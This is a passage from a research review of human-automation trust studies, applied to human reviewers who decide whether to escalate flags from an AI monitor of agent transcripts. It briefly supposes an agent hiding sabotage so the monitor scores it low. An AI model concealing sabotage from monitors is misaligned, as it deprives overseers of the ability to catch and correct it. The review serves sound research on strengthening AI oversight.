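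Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were integrated with the information the students were judging. A poor monitor might similarly mislead reviewers more by highlighting lines inside a transcript than by putting a mark beside the transcript. Meyer varied the warnings and their position but not the amount of feedback, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the students would have adjusted fully with more feedback.

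Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance on silence, while misses reduced only reliance on silence. Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment with red and green cues. Other experiments have found that misses also reduce compliance slightly, or that compliance and reliance are fairly independent. Whether, and how much, false flags reduce reliance on silence matters for AI monitors because false flags can greatly outnumber misses. In the running example, there are about 100 false flags for every miss.

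*A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton) found no sign that false alarms reduced compliance. Sixty undergraduates earned 3 points a second by following a moving box with a mouse. They could also earn 100 points by switching to a hidden window and responding when a cart there was full. A tone sounded when the cart was supposed to be full.

The researchers tested four versions of the tone, which were about equally good at distinguishing full carts from others but had different thresholds. The most lenient version sounded for 91% of full carts and 15% of the others, and the strictest sounded for 67% of full carts and 3% of the others. Participants responded to about 97% of tones overall, with no significant difference between versions. They also did not check more often without a tone when the system missed more full carts. In effect, how often they checked depended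 on how often the tone sounded, regardless of its accuracy.

Participants saw the outcome when they followed a tone, because switching windows revealed the cart. But they found out about a full cart that the system had missed only if they happened to look. A tone from the strictest system was also much stronger evidence of a full cart, with a likelihood ratio of about 22, compared with 6 for the most lenient system.

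Participants lost almost nothing by ignoring this difference. Tones were right more often than not in every condition, and a two-second check would have lost them only 6 tracking points while giving them a good chance of winning 100. Following every tone therefore made sense with all four systems. The researchers also think the small loss from checking explains their result, so the experiment is weak evidence that people cannot learn a warning's accuracy.

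Zuniga and colleagues built a computer model that learned which actions had been rewarded, without any memory of the tone's past accuracy. The model closely matched how often participants switched windows after a tone, although there were only four conditions to match. A reviewer could similarly learn that escalating flags tends to lead to good outcomes without learning the monitor's precision. That habit could fail if the monitor became less precise or the downsides of escalation grew.

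In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss gave 41 students feedback on the accuracy of every decision over 192 trials. The students saw a simulated radar image for one second, then read an aid's estimate of the probability that it contained a target. When the aid estimated 75%, 50% or 25%, targets were present at those rates. With high-quality images, the students reported a target 77%, 52% and 34% of the time, respectively.

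Spain and Bliss consider it a drawback that students also reported more nonexistent targets when the aid's estimate was higher. Some increase is reasonable, because a person should need less evidence from the image when a target is more likely. The effect of labels is harder to defend. The researchers described the aid to some students as an advanced expert system and to others as an obsolete one. With low-quality images and an estimate of 50%, students reported a target 66% of the time with the "expert" aid and 53% of the time with the "novice" aid. The label had this effect even though every student received outcome feedback. Without a group that received no feedback, the experiment can't establish how much feedback contributed to the students' generally good use of the estimates.

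### Visible errors and explanations

People may overreact when they see automation fail. In three studies by Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), *The role of trust in automation reliance*, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

High expectations may be part of the reason. Lee and See cite work in which people who expected automation to be perfect stopped using it when they found it was not. They also describe an experiment in which pilots used an aircraft predictor more appropriately when they knew it was not completely reliable. Telling new reviewers that only one flag in twelve is likely to be true might therefore keep them from overreacting to the first few false flags.

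Explaining the errors has a less predictable effect. When Dzindolet and colleagues told students why the aid might err, the students trusted it and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust. An explanation can make errors seem excusable even though the aid still makes just as many. If a company told reviewers that its monitor often flags routine clean-ups as sabotage, they could recognize some false flags, but they might also become more forgiving of the monitor's errors in general.

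How people learn about errors also matters. Lee and See note that people can judge risk differently when given concrete instances and counts rather than abstract percentages. Hearsay can also counteract experience. In one experiment they report, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were reversed this effect. Lee and See recommend showing operators the automation's past performance and how it depends on the situation.

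### Predictions for a reviewer who sees every outcome

The research suggests several predictions for a reviewer who learns the truth about every case, regardless of whether the monitor flagged it or what the reviewer decided.

- Early distrust should fade if the monitor is good, because evidence keeps arriving even when the reviewer dismisses its flags. Researchers disagree about how fully trust recovers.
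- Trust should follow changes in the monitor with a delay. The delay will be longer for reviewers who average over many outcomes and shorter for those who react strongly to recent ones.
- Reviewers should become less complacent about unflagged cases, because the monitor's misses no longer pass unseen. Heavy workloads could still prevent them from using this information.
- False flags may reduce trust more than the monitor's real value justifies. Dzindolet and colleagues' results support this prediction, but Zuniga and colleagues' participants kept following alarms when checking was cheap.
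- Reviewers' decisions should move towards what the monitor's accuracy justifies, but may not get all the way there. Meyer's students kept responding to invalid warnings, and Spain and Bliss's students were still influenced by a label after feedback on every trial.

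## Experiments that reveal the outcome after every case

The clearest way to test these predictions is to give outcome feedback to some people and withhold it from others. Researchers have rarely done this in studies of people working with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes 74 such studies and finds only 10 that told any participants the correct answer after each case. None of the 74 compared people who got this feedback with people who did not.

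The reanalysis could still compare studies that gave feedback with studies that didn't. It scored how well people did with the AI against the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. Scores were 0.34 standard deviations higher in the studies with feedback, but the 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69. The studies also differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that feedback helps. A few other experiments have varied the feedback itself.

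### Feedback about a good AI

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared outcome feedback with explanations in two online experiments with 1,511 participants. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, then estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The AI was about 79% accurate, better than most participants. After each revision, half of the groups found out what the couple had done. Some groups also saw bar charts of the factors behind the AI's predictions.

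The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate).

Suppose a participant first estimates 40% and the AI estimates 70%. A final estimate of 55% gives a weight of 0.5. A final estimate of 80% goes past the AI's estimate and gives a weight of 1.33, and a final estimate of 30% moves away from it and gives a weight of −0.33.

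Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while the charts had no reliable effect. Feedback had a smaller effect on accuracy, reducing participants' errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second. The second reduction could easily be due to chance.

Ahn and colleagues think people gained so little accuracy because feedback also made them react more extremely. The share of estimates that overshot the AI's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that contradicted it rose from 3% to 7%. After following the AI had made someone's estimate worse, they gave the AI less weight and made larger errors on their next couple of estimates.

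The argument against overshooting the AI's prediction is weaker than the argument against contradicting it. The researchers scored people by the distance between their estimate and the actual outcome, which rewards extreme estimates. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, an estimate of 70% will be off by 42 points on average, while an estimate of 100% will be off by only 30. In the researchers' regression, estimates improved most at a weight of about 2, which is well past the AI's prediction.

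This experiment cannot show whether feedback calibrates people's reliance on AI, because everyone had the same good AI and was right to rely on it more. A method that made people trust any AI more would have produced the same result.

The experiment by Ahn and colleagues casts doubt on the reanalysis's finding that feedback was associated with better results only in studies where the AI also gave explanations. They assigned feedback and explanations at random and found no sign that either made the other more useful. Random assignment makes their evidence stronger, although they tested only one task and two kinds of chart.

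### Telling a good AI from a bad one

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues varied both the feedback and the AI's accuracy. In their third experiment, 420 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. An AI then advised them on five of the questions, and they could change their answers. On the first four, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer the participant had got right and felt very sure of.

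The researchers also randomized whether participants saw the correct answer after each question, and whether they could exchange messages with the AI for up to five minutes or saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the AI's answer on the final question.

| Advice | Outcomes | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
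|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Shown | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | Not shown | 19% | 16% |
| Conversation | Shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | Not shown | 38% | 48% |

The AI's record strongly affected people who saw outcomes but had no detectable effect on those who did not. The apparent preference for the bad AI in the last row could be due to chance.

A bare hint is more like a flag than a conversation is, because it comes without an argument, but the evidence from hints alone is less firm. Showing outcomes widened the gap between the good and bad AI from 3 points to 19, but each group had only about 50 people, so a change of that size could be due to chance. The effect was much clearer in conversations, and Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats in how much feedback mattered.

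On the final question, switching to the AI's answer was always a mistake, so feedback about a good AI made people more likely to give up a correct answer. In conversations, 67% did so with feedback and 38% without it. But they had good reason to switch, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong, and this AI had just been right four times out of four. They had learned the AI's overall accuracy, but they could not tell from it that this advice was wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who has correctly learned that a monitor's flags about logging are usually true could give up a correct judgment when one of those flags is false.

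### Trust that starts high

In the first two experiments, the AI was right on all, half or none of the first four questions, and the final question was one that the participant felt least sure about. The 123 participants in the first experiment saw the correct answers. On the final question, 95% switched to the AI's answer when it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% when it had been right on two and 61% when it had been right on none. The 128 participants in the second experiment did not see the correct answers, and the corresponding shares were 90%, 88% and 89%.

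The 61% is hard to defend. When a question has only two options, an AI that has been wrong four times in a row gives people a reason to choose the option it did not recommend. But participants were close to guessing on these questions, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Participants also weren't paid to be accurate. Even so, many followed an AI that they rated as unreliable, so their decisions did not fully reflect what they had learned about it.

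Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the AI from the beginning and less after they saw errors. They had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the AI proved itself. Among participants with the AI that was always wrong, the share who deferred to it when it disagreed with them fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth. With the AI that was right half the time, the share fell from 77% to 54%.

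Their fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, tested whether a good record raises trust. All participants saw the outcomes. When the AI disagreed with participants on the first question, before it had any record, 83% switched to its answer. On the final question, 90% switched if the AI had been right on all four earlier questions. That rise could be due to chance. The comparison was also unfair, because the design made about three-quarters of the AI's claims true on the first question but only half on the final one. When the researchers compared questions on which the AI was equally likely to be right, the share who switched rose from 74% to 90%. A good record probably does raise trust, but trust that starts this high has little room to grow.

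The same experiment suggests that people learn more readily about an AI than about another person. On the final question, 90% switched for an AI with a perfect record and 55% for one that had been right half the time. When other participants played the adviser, the shares were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may expect an AI to behave more consistently than a person. But the human advisers explained themselves badly, even when arguing for the right answer, and this may have cancelled out the benefit of a good record.

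### Why experience alone was not enough

People who saw no outcomes still noticed some of the AI's errors. In the third experiment's conversations, when the AI disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, 81% switched if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet people who had resisted several wrong arguments trusted the AI no less on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

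Reviewers could respond in the same way. A reviewer who reads a flagged transcript and dismisses the flag may not count it against the monitor until an investigation or a known answer confirms that the flag was false.

People can learn little from five questions, but many more cases may not help if they never see the outcomes. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then labelled each face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. They moved towards the AI by an average of 7 percentage points. They moved further when it contradicted a confident estimate and hardly at all when it agreed with one. This pattern appeared in both earlier and later rounds, whether or not the researchers had told participants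 how accurate the AI was. No group saw outcomes, so the experiment shows only that people's use of the AI was stable without outcome feedback.

### Learning what a confidence score means

A monitor's scores may be systematically too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. In their experiment, 200 participants watched one-second animations of dots in two colours. After each animation, an AI said which colour had more dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The two colours always had the same number of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge its answer.

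Each participant saw 50 trials with one of four AIs, all of which were right half the time.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

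In 50 trials, participants learned to correct for an overconfident AI as well as they learned to use a standard one. They believed 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Their accuracy did not reach the roughly 97% possible for someone who already knew how the AI's confidence worked.

The reversed AI, which was more often right when it was less confident, was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower. In the reversed condition, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions.

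### How the learning model works

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model of what participants believe and how each outcome changes it. Let *c* be the confidence that the AI reports and *v* the probability that the participant gives to its being right. The model draws a straight line between the two on a scale of log odds:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

The intercept *b* is the participant's general trust in the AI, regardless of the confidence it reports. The slope *w* is how strongly the participant responds to differences in that confidence. A participant with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. To do well with the reversed AI, a participant has to learn a negative slope.

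After each trial, the person compares the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with the probability they had expected. They then adjust both numbers in proportion to the error:

new *b* = *b* + *α* × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + *α* × (*g* − *v*) × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to describe conditioning. The learning rate *α* sets the size of the adjustment. The earlier equation for a reviewer's estimate of a monitor's precision works the same way but adjusts only one number.

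Suppose the AI reports a confidence of 0.9 but is wrong. Participants began with an average intercept of 0.60 and slope of 0.69, and we can use a learning rate of 0.18 for both.

1. The log odds of 0.9 are log 9, or 2.20. The participant's own log odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is a probability of about 0.89.
2. The AI was wrong, so the error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
3. The intercept falls by 0.18 × 0.89 to 0.44. The slope falls by 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.20 to 0.34.
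4. The next time the AI reports 0.9, the participant's log odds are 0.44 + 0.34 × 2.20 = 1.18, which is a probability of about 0.77.

If the AI had been right, the probability would have risen only from about 0.89 to 0.90. In this model, an error has a much larger effect than a success only because it is more surprising. The two effects balance out over time if the AI is right 89% of the time at that confidence. Part of the strong reaction to visible errors that Dzindolet and colleagues observed could therefore be ordinary learning.

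Because the slope has fallen, the participant now gives less weight to the AI's confidence at every level. Oddly, this means that if the AI next reports a confidence of 0.1, the participant will give it a 43% chance of being right, up from 29% before the error.

Real participants mostly avoided this problem. The learning rate of 0.18 is a typical value that Li and Steyvers assumed before fitting the model to the data. The rates they estimated from the data depended on whether the AI had been right or wrong, and often differed greatly between the intercept and the slope. With the overconfident AI, the rate after an error was 0.46 for the intercept but only 0.05 for the slope. Those rates would reduce the participant's trust in the example to 0.82 at a confidence of 0.9 and to 0.25 at a confidence of 0.1. In effect, participants concluded that the AI was overconfident but still treated its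 confidence as informative.

After the AI's errors, the non-learners in the reversed condition adjusted their slope at a rate of 0.015, compared with 0.50 for the learners. By the end, their average slope was very close to zero. They no longer took high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, but they had not learned that it was a sign the AI was wrong.

A monitor's scores are unlikely to be reversed across a whole queue, but they could be reversed for one kind of case. For example, a monitor might give its highest scores to routine clean-ups that look like sabotage and lower scores to actual sabotage that the agent has tried to hide. Reviewers might learn to ignore the scores for these cases without learning to look harder at the low ones.

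The model predicts 75% of participants' decisions correctly, so much of their behaviour remains unexplained. Participants had no evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's. A reviewer who reads the transcript has to learn how reliable both the AI's flags and their own reading are, and cannot be sure which one caused a wrong decision.

### When trust did not follow reliability

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave people six times as many trials and found no such learning. Their 80 participants used advice from an automated aid to judge whether images contained more orange or more blue, and saw the true answer after each of 300 trials. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group, by 10 percentage points every 50 trials, and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

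Participants rated their trust every 10 trials, and their ratings did not follow the aid's accuracy in either group. Those who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout. Slow learning cannot fully explain this, because someone who weighted every outcome equally would have ended with an estimate of 75% in both groups, so the difference in trust should have disappeared by the end.

The participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, especially in the group that started with a perfect aid. Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign that people kept relying on the aid as it got worse. But they did not measure reliance directly, and they had no comparison group without feedback, so feedback may have kept people from doing even worse.

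Differences between the two tasks might explain the conflicting results. Li and Steyvers asked people to judge the AI on every trial, and its behaviour never changed, whereas Holland and Neyedli asked people to judge images with an aid that kept changing. Flag review resembles the first task in that a reviewer must decide whether each flag is right, but it resembles the second in that the reviewer's attention is on the transcript and the monitor may change.

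### Learning which cases to doubt

A person can learn how often an AI is right without learning to tell when it is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) reports signs of this among doctors. Each doctor diagnosed 30 cases alone, saw an AI's diagnosis and its confidence, made a final decision and then learned the correct diagnosis. The doctors were 74% accurate alone and the AI was about 71% accurate, so neither was reliable enough to defer to in every case. The AI's confidence matched its accuracy, so it was a useful guide to how far to trust each diagnosis.

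The researchers looked at cases in which a doctor and the AI initially disagreed. When doctors had reported high trust after the previous case, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Changes in trust seem to have made doctors more or less willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

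This part of the study included only 20 doctors, and the researchers did not control how much the doctors trusted the AI. All the doctors saw outcomes, so the study cannot show how they would have done without feedback. It does show that people can still make both kinds of mistake when they get complete feedback.

Information about the case at hand reduced those mistakes. In further experiments with doctors and lay people, Srinivasan and Thomason showed participants reasons the AI might be wrong, but only when a participant's trust was above 8 out of 10. In those cases, participants accepted 10% to 23% fewer of the AI's errors, and their final decisions became more accurate.

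People can score higher on appropriate reliance without getting better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting an AI's advice, without varying outcome feedback. The share of decisions in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% with the plainest format to 66.9% with the most detailed one. It rose because people followed the AI more often, not because they got better at spotting its errors. The AI was right 75% of the time, so always following it would have scored 75%.

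Feedback can teach people which cases to doubt only if those cases look noticeably different from the others. The reanalysis of 74 studies examined learning over time in the three that had suitable data. When the AI was better than they were, people learned to follow it only if the task gave them informative signals. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, the AI's confidence was such a signal.

Feedback may teach people to use an AI's explanations only if those explanations are very reliable. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people used an AI's explanations to predict its decisions and got feedback on each of 20 training trials. When all of the explanations were correct, participants did better than chance by the seventh trial. The groups for whom 85%, 70% or 55% of the explanations were correct never clearly did better than chance during training. This result was exploratory and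 the training was short, so people might learn from imperfect explanations if they had more time.

Feedback can also improve people's own judgement of the material, which gives them another way to catch an AI's mistakes. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants judged which of two texts an AI had written. Those who learned the answer after every trial were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Several participants without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they were using a mistaken rule and had no reason to question it. A reviewer who always dismisses transcripts that contain a polite, well-documented plan might also be relying on a mistaken rule.

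### What made learning easy

In the experiments where participants learned from outcome feedback, the conditions for learning were unusually good. Participants saw the true outcome of every case within seconds, whatever they had decided, and had no reason to dispute it. Reviewers of real AI flags may have none of these advantages.

The AIs' quality was also easy to judge. Li and Steyvers' AIs were wrong half the time, so participants saw plenty of right and wrong answers to compare. The AIs in Jones and colleagues' experiments were right on all, half or none of the early questions. Four right answers in a row are 16 times as likely from an AI that is always right as from one that is right half the time. A reviewer would need to see the outcomes of about 100 flags to get equally strong evidence that 8% of a monitor's flags are true rather than 16%.

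Finally, both kinds of mistake usually counted the same. Li and Steyvers paid participants one cent for each correct judgement, so the best strategy was to choose whichever answer was more likely. A reviewer needs a different strategy if a missed violation is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation. In the running example, most escalations turn out to be needless, even though escalating every flag does less harm than dismissing them all. A reviewer who is told only whether each decision was right or wrong could therefore learn to dismiss flags that they should escalate.

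## Why knowing a flag's reliability may not change what a reviewer does

A reviewer can learn exactly how often a monitor's flags are true and still make poor decisions about them. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguished appraisal errors from intent errors, which they called action errors in that paper. An operator makes an appraisal error by misjudging how well the automation, or the operator working alone, will do, and an intent error by knowing which option is better but still picking the worse one. They also mentioned operators who don't realize they have a choice.

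Suppose again that a missed violation is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, so that a flag is worth escalating if it has more than about a 2% chance of being true. Suppose also that 8% of flags are true. A reviewer who dismisses flags unread because she believes only 1% are true is making an appraisal error. If she knew the figure was 8% and accepted the 2% threshold, but dismissed them anyway, she would be making an intent error. The company's records would look the same in both cases, so to distinguish the two errors the company would have to ask reviewers how likely they thought each flag was to be true.

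Outcome feedback can correct the estimate of 1%. It would teach nothing new to a reviewer who already knows that the figure is 8%.

### Choosing oneself over a better aid

The best-known evidence of intent errors comes from experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes how a set of these experiments from 1999 worked. Students saw 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, for about three-quarters of a second each. About half contained a soldier. After each slide, the students said whether they had seen a soldier and how confident they were, and only then saw an automated aid's answer.

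After the last slide, some students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. All the students could then earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides, and they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count. Among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored the aid's decisions after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

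However, the students had little to lose by choosing to be paid for their own answers. If a student had made 40 errors in 200 slides and the aid 20, the student could expect to earn $4.00 from their own answers and $4.50 from the aid's. Some people would give up 50 cents to be paid for their own work. One student wrote that being paid for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". That choice is a mistake only if the student's sole aim was to earn coupons. A reviewer's situation is different because a missed violation harms other people.

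Some students may also have been making appraisal errors despite the feedback. In one experiment, 23% of those who disused the aid said they trusted themselves more than the aid. People can know the totals and still believe they were unlucky, or that they would do better on the next ten slides. Dzindolet and colleagues think people tend to overestimate their own reliability, so feedback has to cover both their reliability and the aid's.

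Dzindolet and colleagues report that feedback on the aid's superior performance did reduce disuse in a later experiment with the same task, whether students got it after every slide, after the last slide or both. But in the 1999 experiments, most of the students who had learned that the aid was far better still chose their own answers. For a company, the kind of error they were making matters less than the fact that accurate totals were not enough to make them rely on the aid.

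Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in these experiments. But under their theory, higher stakes could also increase disuse, because they make people try harder, and someone who is trying hard may prefer to do the task personally. The researchers mention interviews in which soldiers who had served in the Gulf War said they had turned off their automated systems.

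Cornelius (2015), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, varied the reward for correct decisions (0, 3 or 6 credit points) in a simulation of soldiers deciding whether to fire. Some participants could use advice from a machine that never made a mistake. They made fewer errors than participants without the machine, but the size of the reward had no significant effect. Wrong decisions took longer when participants had the machine's advice. They may have been deliberating about whether to go against it, but response times alone can't establish why people ignored the advice.

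### When the aid answers first

The students who chose their own answers over the aid's had answered every slide before they saw the aid's answer. A reviewer sees the flag first, because it is the reason they are reading the transcript.

Dzindolet and colleagues also describe an experiment in which students saw the aid's answer first. The researchers told them that the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. The students' error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong (misuse) and 0.13 when it was right (disuse). The researchers attribute this difference to automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of looking for information and thinking it through.

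The difference between 0.27 and 0.13 is weak evidence of overreliance, because anyone who gives the aid any weight, even an ideal user, will make more errors when it is wrong. More worryingly, students relied no more on the aid that was right 90% of the time than on the one that was right 60%. They had heard how reliable the aid was, but this seems to have made no difference to how they used it.

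The two experiments also asked for different kinds of decision. Students who answered first later had to choose between their own overall record and the aid's, whereas students who saw the aid's answer first could combine it with what they saw on each slide. The same people might therefore rely too much on individual flags and yet refuse to let the monitor decide anything alone. For example, a reviewer could give too much weight to the flag on nearly every transcript and still oppose escalating all logging flags automatically, even if that policy would do better.

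### Matching response rates to the odds

People may also know how reliable a warning is and use that knowledge badly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested how 138 students responded to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. About 10% responded to all the alarms or to none.

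If nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, matching is a poor strategy. Suppose a share *p* of alarms are true and a person responds to the same share at random. The person responds correctly to *p*² of the alarms and correctly ignores (1 − *p*)² of them, so

share of correct decisions = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

When 75% of alarms are true, this comes to 56.25% + 6.25% = 62.5%. Someone who responded to every alarm would be right 75% of the time.

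Matching can be even more harmful when one mistake is much worse than the other. In the running example, a reviewer who matched would escalate 90 of the 1,089 flags. If the reviewer picked them at random, only about 7 would be real violations, and about 83 other violations would get through. With a loss of 1 for each false escalation and 50 for each missed violation, the total loss would be about 4,200, compared with 999 for escalating everything, even though the reviewer's escalation rate would equal the monitor's precision.

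People often get less out of even very reliable aids than an ideal user would. To study this shortfall, Bartlett and McCarley's *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* compared the performance of people using aids that were right 93% of the time with seven statistical models. A simple calculation shows that a person can add little to an aid this good. In the standard model of detection tasks, someone who would be right 80% of the time alone, and whose errors are unrelated to the aid's, would be right about 94% of the time if they made the best use of both sources. They would overrule the aid only about once in 40 decisions. If they instead overruled it at random on 7% of decisions, to match its error rate, they would be right only 87% of the time.

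A response rate that matches the alarm's precision isn't always a mistake, though. A reviewer who could tell true flags from false ones perfectly would escalate 8.3% of the flags, the same share as a reviewer who matched the precision by picking flags at random. To identify harmful matching, a company would have to check which flags reviewers escalated as well as how many.

Dividing choices between a better and a worse option can also make sense. *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, by Ellerby and Tunney, examined how people choose when rewards persist and accumulate. Suppose two boxes can each hold one coin, which stays there until someone collects it. On every turn, an empty box has a 75% chance of refilling if it is the good box and a 25% chance if it is the poor one. A poor box that nobody has opened for five turns has a 76% chance of holding a coin, slightly more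 than the 75% chance for a good box emptied on the last turn, so it makes sense to open the poor box sometimes.

Flags can work like this if violations continue until someone stops them. If reviewers always ignored flags about network connections because few were true, violations could build up among the ignored cases, and an occasional check would become more valuable. Occasional checks also reveal whether the monitor has changed. But neither reason supports escalating a share of flags equal to the monitor's precision. The right number of checks depends on how fast violations build up, how quickly the monitor might change and how much effort each check takes.

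### Aversion after errors

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms outperform people. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, use the term more broadly for excessive distrust of machines. The narrower kind of aversion is more troubling for reviewers, because outcome feedback shows them the monitor's errors. A reviewer who saw the outcomes of all 1,089 flags in the running example would see that 999 were wrong.

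Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, note that people can be either averse to algorithms or appreciative of them, perhaps because of preconceptions or how they have seen the AI perform. Before the task, the students in the soldier experiments predicted that an automated aid would make about 14 errors on 200 slides and that another student would make about 46. Their later preference for their own answers therefore cannot have come from a belief that machines are bad at this sort of task.

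Some students had another person's answers as their aid instead of a computer's, and 44% of them explained their choice to rely on themselves by saying it was the right or fair thing to do, compared with 17% of students with an automated aid. Some people evidently want to be judged on their own work, whether the alternative is a person or a machine. So a company whose reviewers overrule a good monitor could be wrong to conclude that they dislike AI.

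Experiments with recent AI systems also give reason to doubt that seeing errors usually leads to aversion. Many participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues kept following an AI after seeing it be wrong four times in a row. In the speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues, feedback about the good AI made people follow it more on average, even though it was wrong about a fifth of the time.

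### Beliefs that do not move

Many people do not appear to revise their beliefs about an AI's reliability after most outcomes, although this report has so far assumed that reviewers form such beliefs from the outcomes they see, whether or not they then use them. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 trials with an AI, divided equally between grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and found out whether it was correct. They then rated how likely the AI was to be correct in future, from 0 to 100.

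After 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the rating did not change at all. The change was smaller than five points after 76.4% of trials.

This affects how to interpret the common finding that people learn too slowly from evidence. Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in participants' ratings with those of an ideal learner, who would have a slope of 1. Across all comparable trials, the slope was 0.49, which suggests that people responded about half as strongly as they should have. On trials where the rating changed, the slope was 0.95. The average of 0.49 therefore combines many ratings that stayed the same with fewer that moved about as far as they should have. The researchers warn that 0.95 does not show that people were nearly ideal learners when they learned, because it leaves out every trial on which they should have changed their rating and did not.

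Part of the explanation may be rounding. The ideal learner in the study updates its estimate like this:

estimate = (*S* × starting estimate + number of AI successes) / (*S* + number of outcomes seen).

*S* is the number of past outcomes the starting estimate counts as. Suppose a participant starts at 70% and *S* is 10, a value the researchers used for some participants. One failure should lower the estimate to 7/11, or 64%, and one success should raise it to 8/11, or 73%. By the tenth trial, a success should move an estimate of 70% by only 1.5 points, so someone who rounds estimates to the nearest 5 points would often be right to leave the slider where it was.

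Rounding does not fully explain why ratings stayed the same, because small changes should eventually add up to a visible one. Some participants never changed their rating within a task, even though the AI's results were, on average, as far from their expectations as from other participants'. Both groups' ratings were off by about 30 percentage points at the start of a task. By the end, the average error had fallen to 21 points for the other participants but was still about 30 for those who never changed their rating. Biswas and colleagues could not link this lack of change to participants' knowledge of AI, general trust in automation or enjoyment of thinking. People were more likely to change their rating after a surprising result, and slightly more likely to do so after an AI error than after an equally surprising success.

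Reviewers of rare violations should probably change their estimates even less often. If a reviewer expects 8.3% of flags to be true and *S* is again 10, a false flag should lower the estimate only to 7.5%. About eleven in twelve flags are false, so a reviewer who rarely changes a rating may be learning well or not at all. A company would learn more by comparing reviewers' estimates with the monitor's record after a few hundred flags than by looking for a change after each flag.

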